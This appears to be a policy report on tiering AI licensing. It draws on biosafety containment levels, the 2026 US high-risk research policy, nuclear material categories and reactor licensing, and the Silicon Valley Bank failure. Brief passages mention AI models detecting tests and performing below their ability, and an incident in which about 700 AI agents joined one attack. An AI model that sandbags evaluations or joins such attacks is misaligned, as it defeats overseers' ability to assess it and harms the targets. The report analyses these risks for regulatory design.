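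An understaffed agency may also depend on the companies for its methods. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop its evaluations with the developers it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology says this is a choice, because the government could acquire the expertise itself. It warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards can be influenced by the most technically capable company it deals with. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would limit that influence but would also slow updates to the tiers.

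A well-funded agency could classify the few frontier labs' models itself before release, but not the hundreds of weaker models that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover. For those, self-classification with a public register and random audits is more realistic, provided that a developer who is unsure has to choose the stricter tier until the regulator agrees to a lighter one.

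## Graded containment in biosafety and nuclear licensing

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms and companies that hold nuclear material have worked under tiered rules for decades. Nuclear regulators can often set a tier by weighing the material, while biosafety committees usually have to judge what an experiment might do. An AI regulator's position is closer to that of the biosafety committees.

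### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group describes an organism, while a biosafety level describes a laboratory and how people work in it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts organisms into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults. Group 1 organisms are not associated with disease. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment.

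There are also four biosafety levels, each adding to the one below. This summary draws on an older description by the CDC (the US public health agency) and a chart from North Dakota State University (NDSU).

| Level | Typical work | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Trained staff and standard practices on an open bench |
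| BSL-2 | Organisms that pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access, warning signs, and enclosed cabinets for work that could put droplets in the air |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled | Controlled entry, inward airflow, and decontamination of all waste |
| BSL-4 | Exotic organisms that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits, a shower on exit, and a separate building or isolated zone |

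Under the NIH guidelines, a researcher chooses a biosafety level by starting from the organism's risk group, then considering the particular strain, how it spreads, and what the experiment involves, so the level can differ from the risk group number. The institution's biosafety committee has to approve the chosen level for most of the riskier experiments. Containment for the same organism can vary greatly with the activity. Staff can handle HIV-infected blood samples at level 2, but they need level 3 practices and equipment to work with concentrated virus, and a full level 3 laboratory for industrial volumes.

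A draft of the WHO's laboratory manual calls it a "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level, because risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". The main US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is only advisory and leaves the choice of level to an assessment of each protocol. Biosafety levels therefore depend on expert judgement, though it starts from the organism's known record of causing disease.

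### Organisms with no record

According to an appendix to the guidelines from NIH (2013), an organism missing from the lists for risk groups 2 to 4 does not automatically belong in group 1. Someone has to assess it based on its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms. The Weizmann Institute's copy of the list includes haemorrhagic fever viruses "as yet undefined" among the high-risk agents. On the NDSU chart, a close relative of a BSL-4 organism stays at BSL-4 until data justify moving it.

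Biosafety practice is to handle an unknown organism like its most dangerous plausible relative, rather than always at the highest containment level, and to relax the precautions as evidence comes in.

NIH treats altered organisms similarly. If a researcher combines genetic material from several sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among them. The researcher should initially assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. The biosafety committee must also consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its sources, and may require a higher containment level until it knows more. An organism with material from groups 2 and 3 would thus start in group 3, and could be moved up or down based on later evidence.

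An earlier edition of the CDC manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* warns that unnecessary safeguards add expense and burden for little additional safety, but still advises considering extra safeguards when information is lacking.

NIH is now trying to reduce that burden. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would replace the guidelines and cover all biohazards, not only work with engineered genetic material. According to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (NIH, 2026), one committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the present rules forbid, and institutions would handle minor incidents themselves without reporting them to NIH. In March, ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association, had asked for something similar, a tiered "risk- and capability-based"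 system with less paperwork for well-understood, low-risk research. So even a system with four levels can overburden its lowest-risk research if all research goes through the same approval procedure.

The draft is more cautious about lowering containment. A local committee could lower it for group 2 organisms, but the first request for a group 3 or 4 organism would still need NIH approval. An AI law could similarly let developers move a model into a stricter tier on their own but require the regulator's consent to move a dangerous one down.

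NIH also asked whether risk groups are still useful for genetically modified organisms. ABSA wants to keep the groups because laboratories worldwide understand them. But a risk group assigned to a natural organism becomes less informative the more researchers modify the organism.

### The select agent rules

Biosafety levels are mostly guidance, or a condition of research funding. The United States has stricter, legally binding rules for several dozen pathogens and toxins known as select agents. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before possessing one, and the FBI screens everyone with access. It also needs a security plan and must admit inspectors. A subset of agents called Tier 1 carries further requirements, including checks on staff reliability. Possessing a select agent without the required registration is a crime.

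The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest equivalent in US biology to licensing AI developers. It covers listed organisms and toxins, and toxins only above a set amount, so a laboratory can usually tell whether the law applies. An organism's place on the list may not match its biosafety level, because the list also takes into account its potential for misuse, not just how hard it is to contain.

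A list of named pathogens can miss a new hybrid. In 2021 the CDC added to its list certain hybrids of the original SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. The entry did not cover hybrids of two SARS-CoV-2 variants, and a dispute about one followed within a year.

### The Boston University study

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus that combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with the rest of an older strain. They wanted to know why omicron caused relatively mild illness (Gillum and Vogel 2022). The hybrid was much deadlier to mice than omicron was.

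The team had worked at BSL-3. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that the university's biosafety committee and a Boston public health board had both approved the study. The dispute was about whether the study also needed federal review under a 2017 framework called P3CO. P3CO applied to research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, if researchers could reasonably anticipate that the work would create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

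It was unclear who had funded the work. The preprint credited five NIH grants, and NIH (2022) wrote to the university about them. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied that the authors should not have cited three of the grants, because the study did not arise from them or fall within their scope. The other two had paid for instruments. The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* reported the university's confirmation that it had funded the study itself. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reported that the team's director argued the team therefore owed NIH no report, but called it "a murky world". NIH said it had not reviewed the experiments and was examining whether P3CO applied, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*.

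It was just as unclear whether the team had enhanced anything. The hybrid was more dangerous than omicron but less dangerous than its other parent, the older strain, which the university pointed out had killed more mice. A rule about enhancement has to specify the baseline, and the NIH guidelines avoid this problem by starting from the highest-risk source.

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) interviewed experts who thought the proposal should have been evaluated more rigorously. One of them, Syra Madad, who sat on the federal biosecurity advisory board, said it seemed to meet the P3CO criteria. Other scientists expected the proposal would have passed review, partly because the virus was already so widespread among people, so a review might not have changed the experiment. But the researchers and their funder should not have been arguing about whether a review was necessary after the work was finished.

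The case also shows that two scope rules can treat the same study differently. The NIH guidelines cover research with engineered organisms at any institution that gets NIH money for such research, regardless of who funds a particular experiment. P3CO's coverage depended on who funded the experiment itself. An AI regime that covered only models built for government customers would have a similar gap.

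### From lists to predicted outcomes

An executive order in May 2025 suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes an organism more harmful, until the government wrote a new policy (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the U.S. government's 2024 policy, which sorted research into two categories. The new policy drops both categories, along with P3CO. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) explains that earlier frameworks were built around a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on what the research could lead to.

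Research belongs in the prohibited class if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven dangerous outcomes. If it merely could lead to such an outcome, it is "potential" gain-of-function research, and an independent body must review it before the government may fund it.

Researchers make the first classification and attest to it in writing. Their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative attestations each year. Even a 25% audit would miss three quarters of the wrong ones, so enforcement depends heavily on the agencies' own checks and on the penalty, which is the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

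"Substantial risk" is hard to tell from "potential". The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely, but it gives no numbers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some supporters of tighter rules worry about the vague wording. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are broad enough to hold back work on future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

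These complaints are predictable when a government replaces a list of organisms with a prediction about each experiment. The new test can catch a dangerous experiment on an organism that nobody had thought to list. But researchers used to be able to check the list in minutes, and now they have to predict how a reviewer will judge an experiment that hasn't happened.

Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects remain paused until the guidance and the review body exist. The select agent rules remain in force unchanged. The policy prohibits purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, only if it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make the organism.

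### Nuclear material by weight

US law calls plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium "special nuclear material". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the material's type and quantity to divide it into three categories by how useful it would be to someone building a weapon. Enriched uranium contains a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does, and the masses given for it below are of the uranium-235 alone.

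| Category | Uranium enriched to 20% or more | Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 kg or more | Never | 2 kg or more |
| II | Over 1 kg | 10 kg or more | Over 500 g |
| III | Over 15 g | Over 1 kg | Over 15 g |

Uranium enriched to less than 10% is in Category III if it contains at least 10 kg of uranium-235.

A formula prevents a company from staying in a lighter category by holding several materials. If u is the mass of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, v the mass of uranium-233 and p the mass of plutonium, all in grams, the holding is in Category I when

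u + 2.5(v + p) ≥ 5,000.

A site with 4 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is in Category II. If it acquires half a kilogram of plutonium, which is counted at 2.5 times its mass, the weighted total is 4,000 + 1,250 = 5,250 grams, and the site moves to Category I. It then needs armed guards, several layers of barriers, and a force able to stop an attack. The rules for Category III mainly require a controlled area and a way to detect intruders.

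The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "graded approach" for controls that become stricter as the likelihood and consequences of losing control increase. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, for example, starts its top category at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium, amounts an inspector can verify with scales and a radiation detector.

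People still had to decide where to draw the lines. They could measure which side of a line a material was on, but assessing the danger on each side took physics and judgement. Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that uranium enriched to just under 20%, which several new reactor designs need, could be used in a weapon in sufficient quantity, and they recommended a lower enrichment limit.

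### Research reactors and new designs

The NRC also regulates research reactors more lightly than power reactors. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress directed the agency to impose only the minimum regulation on them that public safety and national security allow, so that research can flourish and low-risk licensees are not overburdened.

Research reactors face lighter requirements than power reactors mainly because they produce much less heat. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, while most US research reactors produce 10 or less. Research reactors hold far less radioactive material and are much easier to cool after a shutdown. Power plants usually plan for emergencies out to about 10 miles. For a research reactor of 2 to 10 megawatts, NRC guidance accepts an emergency planning zone of 100 metres.

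A reactor that is unlikely to have a serious accident may still attract thieves. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 6-megawatt reactor runs on highly enriched uranium, which a thief would prefer to the roughly 5% or less enriched fuel in ordinary power plants. The NRC therefore grades accident risk and theft risk separately. Power plants get heavy security because of the danger of sabotage, not theft. An AI regulator could also grade accident and theft risks separately, since a developer's unreleased model may pose no risk to the public through ordinary use and still need the strongest protection against theft.

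The older nuclear licensing rules suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that many advanced designs do not fit them. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules for any type of reactor. The resulting rule, Part 53, bases more of its requirements on analyses of a design's risks and includes "graded security requirements", according to the NRC's March announcement (2026). It took effect on 29 April (NRC final rule, 2026).

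Part 53 is optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older routes, which remain available. It may change soon, because an executive order requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations as a whole, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The shift from detailed rules to risk analysis accommodates unfamiliar designs, but the regulator has to evaluate more of each applicant's reasoning. The rule also took seven years to produce, far longer than a compute threshold for AI is likely to stay accurate.

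### How well the comparisons fit AI

AI researchers have borrowed from both biosafety and nuclear licensing. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) presented biosafety, with its graded levels and the organisations that define them, as a precedent for machine learning, but did not try to establish how well the practices work. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws on nuclear licensing, among other fields, for the idea that developers should present a structured argument that their systems are safe enough. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), an article for the British policy institute Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued against an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Their objection doesn't rule out borrowing narrower practices.

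How useful the comparison is depends on which part of each system one compares.

| System | What sets the tier | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material categories | Measured type and mass | Training compute |
| Research and power reactors | Power level and purpose | Planned scale and use of a model |
| Part 53 | Analysis of a design's risks | A safety case |
| Risk groups | Record of disease and treatment | Record of incidents after release |
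| Biosafety levels | Judgement about organism and procedure | Capability evaluation and planned activity |
| Select agents | A name on a legal list | A government list of covered models |
| 2026 research policy | Predicted outcome of an experiment | Forecast of a model's capabilities before training |

An outsider can check both training compute and the mass of uranium. But 5 kg of highly enriched uranium is about as dangerous now as it was when regulators chose that threshold, while the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall threefold every year. If the amount of uranium needed for a weapon fell that fast, the NRC would have to cut its threshold to about 185 grams within three years.

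Nuclear security relies heavily on the fact that stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in a site's accounts. Copying a model's weights leaves no such shortfall, because the original stays in place. Taking inventory can therefore help to assign an AI developer's tier, but it cannot show whether the developer's security has worked.

Biosafety's way of handling uncertainty transfers better to AI. Most listed pathogens have infected people, so doctors know roughly what they do. A new AI model is more like a new or altered organism, because it has no such history and evaluators have to infer its hazards from tests. A licensing law could adopt biosafety's default for such organisms and start each model in the tier of the most dangerous model that contributed to it. That might be the model its developer modified, the one whose answers it learned from, or the developer's previous release. Regulators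 would presume, until tests showed otherwise, that the new model had kept its predecessors' dangerous capabilities.

This would catch Model A from the earlier example, the small model that learned from a stronger one's answers, and would give it a tier before training began. But it would also start many small, harmless models in too heavy a tier, because developers often train such models on the answers of frontier models. The law would need a cheap test to move them to a lighter tier.

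The default is weakest for a model that is much more capable than anything before it. Biologists face this problem when a combined organism turns out more dangerous than its sources, but they usually know which organisms they combined. A developer may not know which capabilities a larger training run will add. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, a problem microbiologists don't have.

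Biosafety and nuclear licensing offer little guidance on releasing AI models. Biosafety levels exist to keep organisms inside laboratories, and nuclear plants sell electricity rather than nuclear material, whereas AI developers want customers to use the model itself. The precedents therefore support tiers for storing, testing and internally using models more strongly than tiers for selling them.

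The biosafety rule about procedures is particularly useful for those internal activities. A virus may need a higher containment level for one experiment than for another. Similarly, a model may need stricter containment when it is tested on breaking into computers with its safeguards removed than when it answers customers' questions with them on. If OpenAI and Anthropic had set containment by activity, their hacking tests would have required their strictest isolation, whatever tier the models were in.

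## Bank tiers and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's assets can triple within two years, which is rare for a laboratory's stock of viruses or a reactor's fuel. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a stricter tier of US regulation. The bank failed in March 2023, before the most demanding rules of that tier had taken effect.

Silicon Valley Bank was in the correct tier when it failed. US bank tiers depend mainly on assets, which banks report every quarter, so the case shows that tiers can go wrong even when the trigger is easy to measure.

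### Capital, liquidity and stress tests

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and uses them to make loans and buy bonds that pay back over years. It can fail by losing too much money or by running out of cash.

Capital rules are meant to ensure that a bank can absorb losses. A bank that has $100 billion in assets and owes $92 billion has $8 billion of capital, so it can lose that much and still repay everyone. Regulators set a minimum level of capital, usually as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

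Liquidity rules deal with cash. The main one is the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress

A bank's liquid assets, which it can quickly turn into cash, must equal at least 100% of its expected outflows. An easier version of the requirement counts only 70% of those outflows.

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined crisis, such as a deep recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs some of these tests, and banks run others on themselves.

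Rising interest rates can threaten both a bank's capital and its liquidity. When rates go up, older bonds that pay less lose market value. A bank that holds them to maturity still gets its money back, and accounting rules let it value such bonds at roughly what it paid. But if depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bonds early, it takes the loss.

### The 2018 law and the 2019 categories

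After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter rules for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (Labonte, 2023) describes this as part of an effort to end the problem of banks that are "too big to fail". In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to keep some of these rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

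In October 2019, the Federal Reserve voted 4 to 1 for a rule on prudential standards for large banks, which also made stress tests biennial for many banks, according to vLex's *Bank Regulatory News and Trends*. Mondaq's *FRB Finalizes Framework for Applying Prudential Standards to Large Banks* summarises the rule's four categories.

| Category | Banks covered |
|---|---|
| I (strictest) | The US banks most important to the global financial system |
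| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets |

The accompanying capital and liquidity rule in the Federal Register (2019) lists five measures: size, cross-border activity, short-term borrowing from investors, assets outside banking, and off-balance-sheet commitments. None directly measures a bank's uninsured deposits or how many of its depositors work in the same industry.

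The Federal Reserve supervises large banks with dedicated teams and smaller ones with a shared pool of examiners. In a less publicized change in July 2018, it also raised the threshold between the two groups from $50 billion to $100 billion.

### Growing faster than the phase-in

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. When venture capital boomed in 2020 and 2021, its customers deposited the money they raised, and the bank put much of it into long-term, government-backed bonds. Its assets grew 271% in the three years to the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

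| End of year | Assets | Examiner hours during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $50 billion | |
| 2018 | $57 billion | |
| 2019 | $71 billion | 7,919 |
| 2020 | $113 billion | 6,872 |
| 2021 | $211 billion | |
| 2022 | $212 billion | 24,719 |

The hours come from the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. The review also found that examiners and the bank's managers began discussing the move to large-bank supervision around the end of 2017, as the bank's assets reached $50 billion. After Congress raised the asset threshold, the bank stayed in the lighter tier and its managers made no plan to prepare for the stricter rules.

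The bank's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but its tier depended on a four-quarter average. Averaging prevents one unusual quarter from changing a bank's tier, though it also delayed the change for a bank growing this fast. The average passed $100 billion in June 2021, when the bank already had about $161 billion in assets. The bank then entered Category IV, and the phase-in periods began.

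| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The bank enters Category IV |
| January 2022 | Capital planning rules and monthly liquidity reports begin |
| July 2022 | Rules on managing liquidity risk begin |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails |
| October 2023 | The easier liquidity coverage ratio would have begun |
| 2024 | The Federal Reserve would have run its first stress test of the bank |

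Under the rules in force before 2018, the bank would have submitted its first capital plan by April 2019 and faced its first Federal Reserve stress test in 2020. The new thresholds and phase-in periods together postponed that test by four years, and the bank failed before it took place.

### How supervisors read the lighter tier

The 2018 law loosened the rules for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. Many understood it to mean that examiners should also take less interest in those banks, though it didn't order that. One official told the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General that the central bank's board took the law as a message to reduce the burden, with much less intense supervision below $100 billion than above it. Another said that examiners treated banks with $10 billion and $95 billion in assets alike.

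Scheduled supervision of Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners also planned their work with a risk model the Federal Reserve had developed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For 2019, the model recommended 3,920 hours on the bank's loans and 50 on its liquidity. Examiners spent more hours in total than it recommended, but some thought they had to stay close to its figures, which one employee called "a detrimental handcuff".

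In 2020 the Federal Reserve ranked banks by how badly the pandemic might hurt them. It rated Silicon Valley Bank low-risk because the bank's customers were concentrated in technology and private equity rather than hotels or restaurants, so examiners cancelled five planned examinations. That concentration later helped cause the bank's failure. Supervisors also rated the bank's liquidity "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021, partly because its deposits counted as stable under a standard measure.

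Supervisors had another reason to hold back as Silicon Valley Bank approached $100 billion in assets. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that policymakers and senior officials worried that examiners might "pull forward" large-bank standards to a bank not yet subject to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised the bank, asked for 12 more staff in March 2021, but the large-bank team and its risk specialists weren't at full strength until August 2022. No bank had moved between the two supervisory groups since the stricter rules began, and there was no guidance on how to make the move.

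The old tier's ratings also influenced the new team. In late 2021 the team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided it lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. It downgraded the rating in August 2022.

The larger team found many problems once it began work. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Of these, 24 dated from after June 2021, a share that was high partly because the bank had resolved many older findings. Six findings from November 2021 concerned liquidity, and three from May 2022 concerned the board, internal audit and risk management. In November 2022 supervisors told the bank that its forecasts of interest-rate risk were unreliable.

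One of the new tier's rules also worked as intended. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own 30-day stress test, and it repeatedly fell short. These shortfalls breached regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of them as "operational". They spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank collapsed before they could deliver it.

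### The run of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks, so most depositors could lose money if they stayed and the bank failed. Many knew each other or shared investors, and word spread quickly on social media.

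On 9 March depositors withdrew about $42 billion. They had requested another $100 billion for the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank. Together, these amounts were about 85% of its deposits. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed. Silicon Valley Bank's failure was expected to cost the US deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

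### What the April 2023 review concluded

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, came out on 28 April. It blamed the bank's board and managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the problems and were slow to make the bank fix them. Its fourth conclusion was that the 2019 categories and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards, added complexity and made supervisors less assertive.

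The review compared the rules that applied to the bank when it failed with those it would have faced under the earlier regime.

| Requirement | March 2023 | Earlier regime |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not yet | In full |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Federal Reserve stress test | From 2024, every two years | Every year from 2020 |
| Company-run capital stress tests | None | Twice a year |
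| Paper losses on bonds the bank might sell | Could leave out of capital | Had to count |

The Federal Reserve estimated that under the full liquidity coverage requirement, Silicon Valley Bank's ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022 ($8 billion short) and about 83% in February 2023 ($14 billion short). The ratio would have been below the required 100% in every month from March 2022 on, but the bank would have passed the easier version throughout.

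These figures are the strongest evidence against the 2019 tiers, but they depend on an odd trigger, the bank's foreign exposure. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by bankregblog, explains that the earlier rules applied the full ratio to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Other banks above $50 billion faced only the 70% version. Silicon Valley Bank never reached $250 billion in assets, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. The review acknowledges that the bank might have kept that exposure lower to avoid the full ratio, in which case it would probably have met the 70% version.

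Another $14 billion also would not have covered the withdrawals. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 82.6% implies that the rule assumed net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, but depositors tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. A visible shortfall a year earlier might still have mattered, because the bank would have had to publish its ratio each quarter and either raise cash or explain the shortfall before depositors panicked.

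The capital rule would have revealed less. It would have counted paper losses on the bonds that the bank might sell, cutting its capital by $1.9 billion and its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still slightly above the average for large banks. But the bank had classified most of its bonds as ones it meant to hold to maturity, and neither regime counted losses on those. By September 2022, the bank's total paper losses had reached 110% of its capital.

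The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says stricter requirements would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

### The case against blaming the tiers

Others think the tiers had little to do with the bank's failure. The law firm Davis Polk, which advises large banks, points out that the inspector general's report links the 2018 law to weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. It also notes that the report, unlike Barr's, doesn't blame a less assertive culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Quarles says he told examiners to stop worrying about routine administration and concentrate on dangers such as interest rates and liquidity. No transcript of his meetings with examiners is public, so outsiders can't check his account.

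Davis Polk also cites a group of experts led by Sheila Bair, who ran the federal deposit insurer during the 2008 crisis. The group concluded that supervisors shouldn't have needed enhanced standards to catch such basic mismanagement, and the bank's record supports that conclusion. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. When it did so again in April 2022, it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the measured risk. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Any examiner could have objected to these practices at a bank in any tier.

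The stress tests that the bank missed might even have been reassuring. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable, so the test would have made a bank whose main danger was rising rates look safer than it was. Under the earlier regime the bank would also have had to test itself against scenarios suited to its business, but its managers would have chosen the assumptions.

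American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases. Those explain why 2022 was hard for banks that held long-term bonds, but not why Silicon Valley Bank failed when most others survived.

Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru estimated the paper losses of all US banks after the rate rises, in a study later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. About a tenth of banks had larger losses than Silicon Valley Bank, and about a tenth had less capital, but only about 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. The bank's most unusual feature was therefore its reliance on uninsured deposits, which neither the old tier thresholds nor the new ones directly measured.

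The evidence suggests that returning to the old thresholds would be a partial remedy at best, but it doesn't show that the tiers played no part in the failure. The Federal Reserve OIG attributes the poor handover partly to supervisors not wanting to seem to apply the stricter rules early, an explanation Davis Polk's summary doesn't mention. As Bair's group argues, supervisors could have acted without those rules, but the $100 billion threshold was one reason they didn't.

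### Changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since moved towards lighter tiered requirements. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if one of its three ratings is deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's August 2022 ratings would have met that standard, because supervisors found its governance deficient but its capital and liquidity satisfactory.

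In June 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, said that the thresholds would change soon. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that banks hoped regulators would tie them to economic growth. Walker (2026) writes in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that Deutsche Bank's US arm and American Express would be among the main beneficiaries if an update eased the requirements for those six. By October the Fed was planning to raise the thresholds and reorganise its supervisors into five regions, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. On 1 December EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* that the Fed was considering adjusting fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.

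Such adjustments make sense because inflation pushes banks over a fixed asset threshold without making them riskier, much as cheaper computing pushes ordinary AI models over a compute threshold. But a higher threshold wouldn't have helped with Silicon Valley Bank, which quadrupled its assets in four years.

The dispute over the failure has also reopened. Bowman calls it "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*), and she has hired a consultancy, Starling, to investigate again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as hurried, limited in scope and written by insiders. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling has ties to Quarles, who designed the 2019 categories, and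 that Bowman voted for those categories. Both reviews therefore come from people with a stake in the findings. By July, Starling had asked for more time, according to a news report cited in a later letter from the Senate Banking Committee.

### What carries over to AI licensing

The clearest lesson is that a fast-growing licensee can far outgrow a threshold during a long phase-in period. A licensee that grows by a factor of G each year and has t years to comply after crossing a threshold will be G^t times the threshold size by the deadline. A developer whose training runs grew fivefold a year, as the largest ones have, could be using 25 times the threshold compute by the end of a two-year phase-in. With the 90 days that the July FRONTIER Act allows for most duties, it could be using about 1.5 times the threshold compute.

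Measuring size by an average delays the heavier requirements further, as it did for Silicon Valley Bank, and the FRONTIER Act's three-year totals would have a similar effect. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so a licensing law could start the heavier duties when a developer commits to a run that will cross the threshold. The regulator could start preparing even earlier. One official told the Federal Reserve OIG that examiners should be able to bring in large-bank expertise once a growing bank reaches about $75 billion in assets, three quarters of the $100 billion threshold.

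A single measure of size can also miss concentration. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were dangerous as a group because so many would withdraw their money for the same reason at the same time. Copies of one AI model pose a similar risk because they share its flaws. In OpenAI's July incident, about 700 agents joined the same attack. Two developers with equal compute and revenue could run very different risks if one gives thousands of such agents access to its internal systems and the other gives access to ten. The regulator could ask about this access in the licence application and add conditions without waiting for the developer to change tiers.

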